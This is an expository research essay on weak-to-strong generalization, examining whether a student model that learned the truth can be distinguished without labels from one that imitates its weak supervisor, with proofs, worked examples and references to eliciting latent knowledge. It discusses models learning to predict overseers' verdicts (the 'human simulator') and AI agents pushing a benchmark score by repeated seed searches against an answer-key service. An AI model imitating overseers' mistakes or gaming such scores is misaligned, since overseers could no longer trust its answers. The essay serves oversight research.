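# Whether strong AI students that learned the truth can be told apart from those that imitate a weak supervisor, without the right answers

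## Choosing among strong students without knowing the right answers

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a capable machine-learning model trained only on a less capable model's answers often becomes more accurate than that model. Researchers study it as a small-scale version of a problem they expect with AI systems that outperform people. Human overseers would supply training labels for tasks they only partly understand, and some of those labels would be wrong. A strong model trained on them might use them to identify a task it can already do, or it might learn to predict what its overseers would say, including their mistakes. Correct answers would help distinguish these outcomes, but the overseers who most need those answers will not have them.

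The standard experiment comes from OpenAI, where Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran it in three steps. They trained a small model on correct answers (the ground truth) and had it label a fresh set of examples. This small model is the weak supervisor, and its answers are the weak labels. They then finetuned a large pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone. Last, they finetuned the same large model on ground truth, to get a ceiling: roughly what the student could do if its supervisor never erred. The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

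PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

In one of their experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which was 56.6% accurate. A student built on a much better vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. The student therefore closed 7.6 points of an 18.3-point gap, a PGR of 41.5%. A PGR of 0% means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. Among language models, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap on standard language benchmarks, but usually only about a tenth when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

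All three terms of the formula require ground truth. Researchers can therefore use the formula to study the phenomenon on tasks with known answers, but it doesn't help someone supervising a model on a task where the answers are unknown.

### Where the choice comes in

The same weak labels can produce many different students, depending on the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the weight of any extra terms in the training objective. For instance, Burns and colleagues' best method for language tasks adds a term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions, with a maximum weight of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. They tuned such settings on smaller models and on 8 of their 22 language datasets, and checked results against ground truth many times while developing their methods.

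Someone also has to decide when to stop training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves, for a simplified mathematical model with plentiful data, that a student stopped early enough gives the right answer on every training example, including the mislabeled ones. In the paper's simulations, students trained past that point often fell back to the supervisor's accuracy or below it. The loss on the weak labels is a poor guide to when this happens. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues gained about 10 points of PGR by stopping according to ground truth instead of held-out weak labels.

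Another choice is the random seed, which sets the accidental parts of training, such as the order of the examples. A recent attempt to automate this research shows how much a search over seeds and methods can rely on the correct answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents try to raise PGR on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, whereas two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The agents had no labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a service that returned a PGR computed from the correct answers. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the best-scoring model, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

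The agents' best method carried over to new datasets in mathematics and coding, so the 0.97 is not just due to lucky random seeds. However, the search that produced it used an answer key. When Wen and colleagues tried another high-scoring method on a production-scale model, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

### What a label-free rule may use

Label-free selection means choosing among students, checkpoints or settings by a rule that uses no ground truth. Such a rule may use:

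- the inputs, in any quantity;
- the weak labels, along with the supervisor's confidence in each;
- the outputs of every candidate student on any input, which covers its confidence, its answers to reworded versions of an item, and its agreement with the supervisor or with other students;
- the training recipe and the record of the run, such as how quickly a student came to fit the weak labels;
- the internal activations of the student, but only where a method explicitly calls for them.

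*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) formalises a version of this generous allowance. The chooser knows the full distribution of inputs, every supervisor's answer to every input and the learning procedure, and may train any number of candidate students, but has no measurement of the truth. If a choice is impossible under those terms, more unlabelled data will not make it possible.

A method for choosing among students may not use the correct answers or any score computed from them. Two practices are borderline. Burns and colleagues' confidence term sets its threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as positive, which relies on knowing that the two classes are about equally common. A team may also tune its settings on tasks with known answers and reuse them on a task whose answers are unknown. Neither practice reveals the answer to any item in the new task, so it seems reasonable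 to allow both if we count them as assumptions. The second, for example, assumes that supervisors err in similar ways on both sorts of task.

### Truth-tracking and imitation

Accuracy alone is a poor way to define the two kinds of student, because a student can be right for reasons that will not last. It is better to define them by how they would answer if the supervisor's error changed while the truth stayed fixed.

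Burns and colleagues made one suitable set of weak labels by taking the correct answers and flipping them on the longest items, as if the supervisor were right on short texts and wrong on long ones. For a short item whose true answer is "yes", the supervisor also answers "yes". If we add irrelevant sentences until the item counts as long, the true answer is still "yes", but the supervisor's answer becomes "no". A student that learned the truth still answers "yes", while one that imitates the supervisor switches to "no".

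A second condition is necessary, since a student that answers "yes" to everything would pass that test. Suppose someone pads the item and also alters its content so that the correct answer becomes "no". The supervisor, wrong about long items, still answers "yes". A truth-tracking student must change its answer to "no", while an imitating student keeps answering "yes". In general, a student's answers change only with the correct answer if it tracks the truth, and only with the supervisor's answer if it imitates the supervisor.

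A student that learned the truth and one that imitates its supervisor will give different answers only if the supervisor's errors are systematic, meaning that something in the input predicts them. If the supervisor errs at random, and less than half the time, the best prediction of its label is the right answer, so a student that only predicts its supervisor will still arrive at the truth. When Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random, the student became far more accurate than the labels. Human errors are unlikely to be random.

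In another of their experiments, they added a sentence to every item stating the weak label, so that copying the supervisor took no skill. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence term, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. The students were evidently capable of imitation all along, and they had imitated less on the original tasks partly because the supervisor's answers were hard to predict.

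The definition describes how the students differ but doesn't provide a way to detect the difference. To run the padding test, someone must know that the padding did not change the true answer. This is easy to know with irrelevant sentences but much harder with, say, a change to a large program whose flaws no reviewer can find.

### Truthfulness and honesty

Truthfulness is often confused with honesty. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if the speaker believes it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms precisely for an AI system that has its own model of the world, separate from the world itself. A truthful answer matches the actual value of the thing in question, while an honest answer is the most probable value according to the system's model, given what the system has observed.

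Friedl and colleagues illustrate the gap between honesty and truthfulness with a football referee who relies on linesmen that are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen are wrong and the referee follows them, the call is honest but untruthful, and nobody in the referee's position could have done better. Another referee wrongly suspects perfectly reliable linesmen of taking bribes and overrules them. That call is also honest but untruthful, this time because of the referee's mistaken belief. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a system's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones when both causes are absent, meaning that the observations are enough to determine the answer and the system is capable enough.

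Truth-tracking is a matter of truthfulness, since it concerns how a student's answers relate to the facts. An imitating student is dishonest if its own model of the world favours a different answer from the one it gives. But if it has learned no more than its supervisor, repeating the supervisor's answer may be its honest best guess, and no selection rule could get a better answer from it.

Truth-tracking and honesty do seem to vary separately in current systems. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures accuracy by comparing a model's belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing what the model states under a prompt that invites lying with the belief it expresses under a more neutral prompt. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not reliably more honest. However, the "belief" in this measurement is another output, so a student that gave its supervisor's answer under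 both prompts would count as perfectly honest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. Truth-tracking does have an operational definition on any task with an answer key.

### Awkward cases

Real students will seldom purely learn the truth or purely imitate their supervisor. In an invented example, a student tracks the truth on 70 easy items and its supervisor on 30 hard ones. The supervisor gets 63 of the easy items and 15 of the hard ones right, a total of 78. The student gets all 70 easy items right and copies the supervisor on the rest, so it scores 85. A ceiling model scores 97. The student's PGR is therefore 7/19, or about 37%, which would look respectable in a published table even though the student has recovered none of the gap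 on the hard items, where oversight matters most.

So the definitions have to apply item by item, and anyone who claims that a student tracks the truth has to specify on which items. Averages can hide differences between items even when the labels are perfect. Burns and colleagues finetuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on puzzles overall, but on hard puzzles they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse.

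If the supervisor happens to make no mistakes on the test items, even the full answer key cannot separate a student that learned the truth from one that imitates the supervisor, because both will score 100% if they are good at what they do. PGR cannot separate them either, because the supervisor's own score of 100% leaves no gap to recover. The students still differ by the definition above, since they would give different answers on items the supervisor got wrong. That difference is worth worrying about unless the test items are the only ones that matter, which is rarely the case.

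Finally, suppose a student copies the same supervisor but reverses the answer at random on a tenth of the items. It gets about 72 items right instead of 78. It disagrees with the supervisor on 10 items, more than the mixed student did, but only about 2 of those disagreements are corrections. By the definition it is an imitator with noise added, because the likelihood of each answer depends on the supervisor's answer and not separately on the truth.

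Rules that reward variety would select for this case. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss proposals to favour models whose answers are harder to predict. The idea is that an imitator's answers would be more uniform. The counterexample is a model that works out which situations a human would consider possible, picks one at random and reports it. Its answers are highly varied but contain no more information than the human had.

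### Visible and hidden disagreement

Choosing a student without knowing the right answers can refer to two different problems, and evidence on one is often of little use for the other.

In visible disagreement, the candidates give different answers and nothing available shows which candidate is right. Two checkpoints from the same run might differ on 8% of a test set, with one closer to the weak labels. The closer one may be copying more errors, or the other may have learned less. A modest number of correct answers would be enough to choose between them. In the setting that Li and Cai analyse, the expected loss from a poor choice shrinks in proportion to the number of correct labels collected. The number needed depends on how many independent ways the candidates differ, not on the student's size or complexity.

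In hidden disagreement, the candidates agree on every item that anyone can check and differ only on items that nobody can. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels, which are all correct. Predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's verdict both fit these labels perfectly, but they give different answers on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, with a "direct translator" that reports what the model knows and a "human simulator" that reports what a person would conclude. Collecting more correct answers does not help, because the candidates agree on every item for which people can supply one.

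One could run both candidates on the difficult code and see them disagree, but nobody can obtain the correct answers for that code, which would normally resolve the disagreement. This also assumes that the difficult cases are available in advance, and the test set will not include a program with a kind of flaw that no one has thought of yet.

### Ranking, certifying and the range of possible worlds

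Ranking two students means finding which is better, while certifying a student means establishing that it meets some standard, such as beating its supervisor or being accurate enough to rely on. A ranking is not enough to decide whether to deploy the better student, because both may imitate the supervisor.

Li and Cai show that certifying that a student improves on its supervision and picking the best student are separate problems, at least for linear learners scored by squared error. Their candidates are copies of one learner trained on different mixtures of several supervisors' labels. In the main case, whether a student improves on its own supervision depends on a part of the truth that it cannot represent, while which student is best depends on a part that it can. Someone could therefore know that every candidate improves on its supervision without knowing which is best. Conversely, given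 exact knowledge of how the supervisors learned, the unlabelled data sometimes determine the best candidate but not whether it improves on its supervision. Finetuned language models do not satisfy the theorems' assumptions, but there is no obvious reason why solving one problem would solve the other for them.

The last distinction is whether a rule must work in every world consistent with the data or only in the likely ones. Christiano and colleagues deliberately adopt the stricter standard. In their method, one side proposes a training strategy and the other looks for a possible case in which it fails. A single coherent case is enough to reject the strategy, however improbable the case is. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem uses the same standard. It shows that a training strategy indifferent between equally capable systems may produce the imitator, but it doesn't estimate how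 often. Actual training probably favours some solutions over others. If it happens to favour those that track the truth, a rule with no guarantee might still choose well nearly every time.

That "if" is a prior, an assumption about which students or worlds are more likely, and it needs its own evidence. The experiments with language models provide some, since students usually beat their supervisors. However, Burns and colleagues point out that their students had no particular practice at imitating small language models, while future systems will have learned from enormous amounts of human writing and should be very good at predicting what people will say. A rule that worked well for choosing among their students could work considerably worse for future systems.

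## Why one supervisor's labels do not show which student is right

Suppose two students, f and g, and their supervisor answer the same 100 yes/no questions. All three agree on 70. On another 22, the students agree with each other but not with the supervisor. On the last 8, g agrees with the supervisor and f does not. Someone has to choose between f and g without an answer key.

The argument that no rule can make this choice reliably has four premises:

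1. The students f and g give different answers to some items.
2. Two states of the world are possible. In one, every answer that f gives is correct, and in the other, every answer that g gives is correct.
3. Everything the rule may use is the same in both worlds: the inputs, the weak labels, the students' outputs, and the record of their training.
4. The rule's choice depends only on what it may use, and perhaps on chance.

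A rule without a random element therefore picks the same student in both worlds, and in one of them it picks the wrong one. Adding randomness doesn't help much. If a rule picks f with probability p, it errs with probability 1 − p in the world where f is right and with probability p in the world where g is right. These add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more. No rule can have a better worst case than a coin toss, which errs with probability a half in both worlds.

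The supervisor's labels are the same in both worlds, but 30 of them are wrong if f is right and 22 if g is right. A million more unlabelled questions would not solve the problem, since the supervisor's answers to them could also be the same in both worlds. The argument holds even if neither student is perfect, as long as f is better in one possible world and g is better in another. It applies to the students' internal activations too, since they come from the same training on the same labels. Using them to tell which student is right requires an assumption about how activations relate to the truth.

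Agreement and disagreement do rule out some possibilities, and *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) works out which ones from counts of answers alone. Two experts who disagree cannot both be perfect, but two who agree on everything could have any score from 0 to 100%. In the example, f and g must have at least 8 errors between them, so at least one of them has 4 or more, but the counts don't show which. The paper applies the same logic to 25 comparisons of chatbot replies, graded both by the people who built the dataset and by the language model GPT-4. No possible answer key puts both graders above about 46% accuracy on all three verdicts. This is enough to warn that at least one grader is unreliable, but not to identify which.

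### The same argument for trained students

Li and Cai prove, for linear learners scored by squared error, that such a pair of worlds can exist even when the students are produced by training. Each input in their construction consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor labels each input 2u + z + v. The student cannot represent v, so it learns 2u + z.

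Now suppose the truth is either ½u + v or its negative. In the first case, the supervisor's mean squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the student is worse than its supervisor. In the second case, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so the student is better. The inputs, the labels and the student are identical in both cases, so any rule for deciding whether the student has improved on its supervisor is wrong at least half the time in one of them. The general reason is that the labels stay the same if we add something to the truth and subtract it from the supervisor's error.

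Someone who can blend the candidate students may not need to know which is better. Li and Cai include a second supervisor with the labels −2u + z − v, and which of the two resulting students is better depends on which truth holds. But a student trained on an even mixture of both sets of labels has an error of 2.25 in either case, close to 2, the lowest error any mixture can achieve. Blending is less useful when the answers are yes or no and the candidates contradict each other.

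### If one world is more likely than the other

A sensible rule should bet on the likelier of the two worlds, but the odds must come from something other than the observed data. A full description of a world specifies both the correct answer and the supervisor's label for every item. Each of the two worlds therefore makes the observed data certain, so seeing the data cannot change the odds between them. Someone who thought f's world nine times as likely beforehand should still think so afterwards. If those odds were good, they can choose f and expect to be right nine times in ten, but in g's world they will be wrong every time.

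In practice, the prior often enters as an assumption about how the supervisor errs. Suppose that the supervisor is right 70% of the time, independently on each item. It agrees with g on all 8 contested items, which is about 880 times as probable if g is right as if f is right (0.7/0.3 to the eighth power). Suppose instead that the 8 items are all long texts, and that the supervisor is either right about all long texts, with probability 0.7, or wrong about all of them. The same agreement is then only 7/3 times as probable if g is right. The labels and the 70% are the same in both calculations, and the labels do not show which assumption about errors is correct.

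*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) gives the general statistical result. If the data depend on only one part of a model, then given that part, the data cannot change beliefs about the rest. In the paper's example, an HIV survey of 787 people has 52 positive results, 699 negative results and 36 missing ones. Between 6.6% and 11.2% of the sample must be positive, depending on how many of the missing results are. A larger survey would measure everything else more precisely, but it would not help estimate the share of positives among the missing results. Items on which f and g disagree are like the missing results.

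The data can still provide indirect information about the unknown part of a model when the known part limits it, as the survey limits the overall rate to that range. The data can also seem to support an assumption that nobody can test. Gustafson gives two models of the survey equal weight, and the data raise the weight of the one that assumes results went missing at random to 79%. This happens because the two models used different priors for how many results would be missing. Confident odds from a label-free method could arise in the same way, so it would help to check which of the method's assumptions produced them.

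A more substantial version of the reply appeals to pretraining. A strong model has read a lot of mostly accurate text, so when it disagrees with its supervisor, it may usually be right. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from tasks with known answers. Applying it to a new task relies on a prior assumption, perhaps a reasonable one, that the new task resembles those.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

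In general, estimating a student's accuracy is no easier than finding the right answer to every item, even though accuracy is a single number. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows this for an estimator that has more information than a label-free rule. The estimator knows everything about the inputs and correct answers in one setting, and everything about the inputs in a second setting, where the relation between inputs and answers may differ. A labelling rule gives the probability of each answer for each input. By Proposition 1, without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy in the second setting is identifiable if and only if the available information and assumptions leave just one possible labelling rule there.

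One direction of the proof is easy, because if only one labelling rule is possible, anyone can compute how often a classifier's answers match it. For the other direction, suppose two labelling rules both fit everything known. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that answers "no" wherever "yes" is more probable under the first rule than under the second, and "yes" wherever it is less probable. If "yes" has a probability of 80% under the first rule and 40% under the second, the classifier answers "no" and is wrong 80% of the time under the first and 40% under the second. Its error is higher under the first rule wherever the rules differ, so its total error is also higher under that rule. A method given the same data in both cases must return the same estimate, which cannot match both errors.

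Garg and colleagues design this classifier to bring out the difference between the labelling rules. Another classifier might have the same accuracy under two rules, but with errors on different items. So the proposition shows that a method that has to work for any student needs assumptions strong enough to determine the right answers, not that every student's accuracy is unknowable.

They also show in Corollary 1 that no single method works for every kind of change between settings. Suppose half the items in the old data have the answer "yes", and a certain keyword appears in 80% of the "yes" items and 20% of the "no" items. In the new data, the keyword appears in 74% of all items. If "yes" items have become more common but otherwise look the same as before, 90% of the new answers are "yes". If instead the keyword has become more common but predicts the answer as well as before, about 64%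 are "yes". The new inputs fit both explanations equally well, so they can't be used to tell whether a model that answers "yes" to everything is 90% accurate or about 64% accurate.

People have still estimated accuracy successfully. The same paper presents a method based on the model's confidence, and its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and language benchmarks. Garg and colleagues say that the method must fail under some kinds of change. Its success is evidence that the changes in those benchmarks were ones it can handle, but they could confirm this only because the benchmarks have answer keys.

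### One annotator and a continuum of explanations

A supervisor whose errors follow a simple pattern might seem to offer a way out, because one could estimate the pattern and correct for it. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, examine a favourable case. Their annotator answers yes/no questions, and once the true answer is fixed, its chance of error does not vary with the score that a separate model has given the item. Write α for the chance that the annotator says "yes" when the truth is "no", and β for the chance that it says "yes" when the truth is "yes". Then, for items with a given score:

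observed share of "yes" labels = α + (β − α) × true share of "yes"

Only the left side of the equation can be observed. Proposition D.1 states that a continuum of combinations of error rates and true answers produces the same data, so long as the observed share stays away from 0 and 1. In the proof, α is any value below the lowest observed share and β is any value above the highest. Solving the equation for the true share then always gives a result between 0 and 1, so each such pair gives a valid explanation of the labels.

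In Hanada and Futami's numerical example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the share of "yes" labels rises steadily from 35% at the lowest score to 65% at the highest. The first two rows below are their explanations of these labels. The other two follow from the same formula.

| α: "yes" when the truth is "no" | β: "yes" when the truth is "yes" | True share of "yes", lowest to highest score | Annotator's accuracy |
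|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 25% to 75% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 31% to 69% | 90% |
| 0% | 100% | 35% to 65% | 100% |
| 0% | 70% | 50% to 93% | 79% |

The labels could therefore come from an annotator who never errs, if the right answers are hard to predict, or from a mediocre annotator, if they are easier to predict. Requiring the annotator to be better than chance does not help, because the annotator in every row already is.

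The rows also differ in which student is best. Under the first three explanations, the best student answers "yes" only when the score is above one half, but under the fourth it answers "yes" to everything. Students trained to match these two would disagree about every item with a score of one half or less, and no one could tell from the labels which was right.

The first three rows lead to the same student because half the true answers in each are "yes". *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (Bakshi and Maity, 2023) assumes that errors depend only on the true answer, that the annotator is better than chance, and that the learner knows how common each true answer is. It proves that even then, the labels determine the best classifier only when there are two equally common classes.

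The best student answers "yes" when the annotator's rate of "yes" labels is more than halfway from α to β. If the classes are balanced, this halfway point equals the overall share of "yes" labels, which anyone can count. The overall share is elsewhere between α and β when the classes are unbalanced, so the halfway point is unknown. In Bakshi and Maity's simulations, a method based on this idea did as well as training on correct labels when the classes were balanced and the sample was large. It did worse, even with large samples, when 35% of the true answers were positive.

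Nobody can tell from noisy labels whether the classes are balanced, so this has to be known from another source. Burns and colleagues' confidence term depends on the same knowledge. The exception also covers only errors whose probability depends only on the true answer. If a supervisor tends to mislabel long texts, balanced classes will not protect the student from those errors.

With more than two possible answers, there is no exception. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, describe an item that an annotator would place in three classes with probabilities of 25%, 45% and 30%. One set of error rates implies true probabilities of about 18%, 59% and 23%, and another implies 13%, 70% and 17%. They note that successful methods for learning from one noisy label per item all add an assumption, such as that the items a model fits most easily are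 correctly labelled. More annotators can make the error rates identifiable, depending on how their errors relate.

### What the supervisor's accuracy adds

Suppose now that someone does know how accurate the supervisor is. For yes/no questions, it is possible to work out exactly how much this helps. Let a be the supervisor's accuracy, d the share of items on which student and supervisor disagree, and x the share of items on which they disagree and the student is right. With only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. So the supervisor is right on d − x of the items through disagreements, and on the remaining a − (d − x) through agreements, where the student is right too. Adding the x items that only the student gets right gives:

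student accuracy = a − d + 2x

Here a is known and d is easy to count, but x is hidden. It cannot be larger than d, or larger than 1 − a, the share of items that the supervisor gets wrong. For a supervisor with an accuracy of 0.70, these limits leave the following ranges:

| Disagreement d | Lowest possible student accuracy | Highest possible student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
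| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

If a supervisor is wrong on 30% of items, a student that disagrees with it on 30% could be perfect or could be worse than a coin toss. A student that disagrees on only 3% has an accuracy close to the supervisor's. It can have corrected at most 3 of the supervisor's 30 errors per hundred items, so it must share at least 27. Knowing a can therefore identify a student that has mostly copied its supervisor's errors.

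If a supervisor is better than chance, no level of disagreement with it can prove that a student is more accurate. The student's accuracy minus the supervisor's is 2x − d, where d is the share of items on which they disagree and x is the share on which they disagree and the student is right. The student is therefore more accurate exactly when it is right on more than half of the disagreements, which nobody has observed. The supervisor's own accuracy, a, is not in the formula and matters to the comparison only at the extremes. For example, if a supervisor is right on 90 of 100 items and the student disagrees with it on 25, the student can be right on at most 10 of those 25 and must be less accurate overall.

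In the opening example, knowing that the supervisor is 70% accurate would rule out g being right on every item, because the supervisor would then be 78% accurate. But it would not show which student is better. If f is right on every item, the supervisor scores 70, f scores 100 and g scores 92. Suppose instead that g is right on the 8 contested items, both students are right on the 22 where they disagree with the supervisor, and all three are wrong on 8 of the 70 items where they agree. The supervisor still scores 70, but g scores 92 and f scores 84.

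Li and Cai prove a stronger result of this kind for linear learners. Their supervisor learned from correct answers by a known method and is as good as its limited features allow. Its squared error is known, and so is the error the student would have if it learned from correct answers. Two possible truths still fit all of this. The supervisor's error is 5 under both, while the student's is about 4.8 under one and 7.5 under the other. Any rule for deciding whether the student did better than the supervisor is again wrong at least half the time under one of the two.

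Medical researchers face a similar problem when they judge a new diagnostic test against an established but imperfect one. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two methods that correct for the established test's known error rates. Its simulations cover tests whose errors are independent given the patient's true condition and tests whose errors are related, and both methods fail when the errors are related. In the yes/no case, if the student's and supervisor's errors were independent in this sense, the student's accuracy would be (a − d)/(2a − 1), where a is the supervisor's accuracy and d is how often the two disagree. With a = 0.70 and d = 0.30, the formula gives 100%. With d = 0.03 it gives about 168%, which is impossible, so the errors cannot be independent in that case. Independence is much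 less plausible for a student trained on its supervisor's labels, errors included, than for two separately developed blood tests.

All of this assumes that a is known, but measuring a also requires correct answers. Someone must have checked the supervisor's answers against them on items like those in question, since a supervisor that scores 90% on last year's easy problems may do much worse on this year's hard ones. The measurement also has to be precise. An estimate of 70% based on 200 checked items has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. When d is 0.03, the range extends only 3 points either side of its middle, which is half that margin.

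Any correct answers available are better used to check items on which the student and supervisor disagree. If the student is right on 60% of these, about 150 checked disagreements are enough to keep the chance of a wrong verdict below 5%. If it is right on 55%, about 600 are needed, because halving the margin over 50% quadruples the number of checks, the same pattern that Li and Cai derive for their learners. Checking items at random takes far more checks. When the student and supervisor disagree on 3% of items, it takes about 5,000 random checks to cover 150 disagreements. These numbers are feasible for many tasks, provided that somebody can tell who is right on the disagreements.

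## What several independent judges add, and what shared errors take away

Three annotators' labels can be enough to work out how accurate each annotator is, whereas one annotator's labels fit many combinations of error rates and true answers. The main condition is that the annotators' errors are independent given the truth, which means that once we know the right answer to an item, learning that one annotator got it wrong doesn't help us predict whether another did. Statisticians worked out the main cases around 1980. The mathematics is the same for any source of answers, so a "judge" here may be a person, a weak supervisor or a student.

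### Three judges with independent errors

Code "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. Suppose that half the true answers are "yes" and that each judge is equally accurate on both kinds of item. Now multiply two judges' answers to the same item. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. Each answer equals the true answer times +1 if the judge is right, or times −1 if the judge is wrong, so the true answer appears twice in the product and cancels. If the errors are independent, this leaves:

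average product for judges i and j = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)

where aᵢ is the accuracy of judge i. Let judges A, B and C have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so that 2a − 1 is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The average products are 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. Anyone can compute these from the answers alone. In 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, the contributions of B and C cancel, leaving the square of A's 0.8. The square root gives A's accuracy of 0.9, and the same method works for B and C.

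Two judges would not be enough to determine each one's accuracy. The average product of 0.24 for B and C fits accuracies of 80% and 70%, but also 70% and 80%, or 65% and 90%. Hanada and Futami describe a continuous range of such pairs that all give the same frequencies of answers.

Three judges still leave two possible solutions, because 0.64 has a second square root, −0.8, which would make A right only 10% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. This solution swaps the names of the two answers and fits the data equally well, so choosing between the two requires an assumption. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, assume that more than half of the judges beat chance. Assuming that one particular judge beats chance is also enough.

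The same paper extends the calculation to any number of judges and to unbalanced classes. It subtracts each judge's average answer before multiplying, which turns the average products into covariances. Each covariance is still a product of one number per judge:

vᵢ = √(1 − b²) × (2πᵢ − 1)

Here πᵢ is the average of judge i's accuracy on "yes" items and on "no" items, and b is the share of true "yes" answers minus the share of true "no" answers. Fitting this pattern to the covariances gives every vᵢ, and multiplying the answers of three judges at a time gives b. These values and each judge's average answer determine the judge's accuracy on each kind of item. The error in estimating b shrinks with the square root of the number of items, the same rate as counting the true answers would give.

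Researchers more often use a model that Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979, which makes the same independence assumption. Fitting the model means finding the error rates and class shares that make the observed answers most probable. The usual algorithm alternates between estimating the true answers and re-estimating the error rates, and it can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal.

Kruskal's theorem, a result about three-way tables, covers questions with more than two possible answers. Here, the table records how often each combination of three judges' answers occurs. If the judges are informative, the theorem implies that there is only one way to split the table into groups, one per true answer, so that the judges' answers are unrelated within each group. As before, the split does not show which group belongs to which true answer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Instant*, define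 informative as having an error matrix of full rank, which means that no true answer produces a pattern of responses that some combination of the other patterns would reproduce. They prove that three informative labels per item are both sufficient and necessary.

Extra information about the items can replace the third judge. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two diagnostic tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Hanada and Futami create the two populations from a single dataset by splitting it into items with low and high scores from a separate model. For each annotator, let δ be the rate of "yes" labels when the truth is "yes" minus the rate when the truth is "no", and let μ be a group's share of true "yes" answers. Then:

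- the difference between the groups in an annotator's rate of "yes" labels is δ(μ₁ − μ₀);
- the covariance of the two annotators' labels within a group is δ₁δ₂μ(1 − μ).

The differences give the ratio of δ₂ to δ₁, and the covariances give the rest. Each of the two groups provides three frequencies: how often each annotator says "yes" and how often both do. These six frequencies determine six unknowns, namely two error rates per annotator and one μ per group.

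The theorem requires that μ differs between the groups, that both annotators beat chance, that their errors are independent, and that their error rates are the same in both groups. A supervisor that mislabels long texts would violate the last condition if long texts tended to get high scores.

Real annotators rarely meet such conditions exactly, but the approach can still be useful. Hanada and Futami tried the three-judge version on photographs that three people had each classified, with no assurance that their errors were independent. Adjusting a model's probabilities to match the average vote increased its calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, when measured against the dataset's reference labels, even though the error had seemed to fall from 2.8 points to 0.45. An estimate that used only the votes to infer and correct for each annotator's error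 rates also showed the increase.

### A supervisor, its imitator and a better student

Suppose the three judges are a supervisor with an accuracy of 70%, a student that copies the supervisor but flips 5% of the answers at random, and a truth-tracking student that is right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of the other two judges' errors. The imitator's accuracy is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 68%. The average products are 0.9 for the supervisor and the imitator, 0.32 for the supervisor and the truth-tracking student, and 0.288 for the two students. For the supervisor, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.32 / 0.288 = 1, which corresponds to perfect accuracy.

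| Judge | True accuracy | Accuracy according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 70% | 100% |
| Imitating student | 68% | 95% |
| Truth-tracking student | 90% | 66% |

The best student comes last because the figures in the right-hand column are each judge's rate of agreement with the supervisor. The formula finds a hidden variable that accounts for everything the judges have in common, and here that variable is the supervisor's answer. The two students' answers are independent given the supervisor's answer, which therefore meets every condition that the truth was supposed to meet. The data can't show whether the hidden variable is the supervisor's answer or the truth.

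More items would only make the wrong figures more precise. Assuming that most judges beat chance does not help either, because all three do in both columns. Majority voting, which would be right 71% of the time, is also a poor remedy because the supervisor and its imitator outvote the better student whenever they agree.

Dependence much weaker than a near-copy's can also reverse the ranking. Suppose two judges are each right 70% of the time and a third, with independent errors, is right 90% of the time. If the correlation between the first two judges' errors is above about 0.19, the formula ranks the best judge last. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.60 among three leading models from different companies, whose accuracy averaged 71% on one dataset of paired chatbot replies. If the two weaker judges in the example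 had that correlation, the formula would estimate their accuracy at 91% and the best judge's at 70%.

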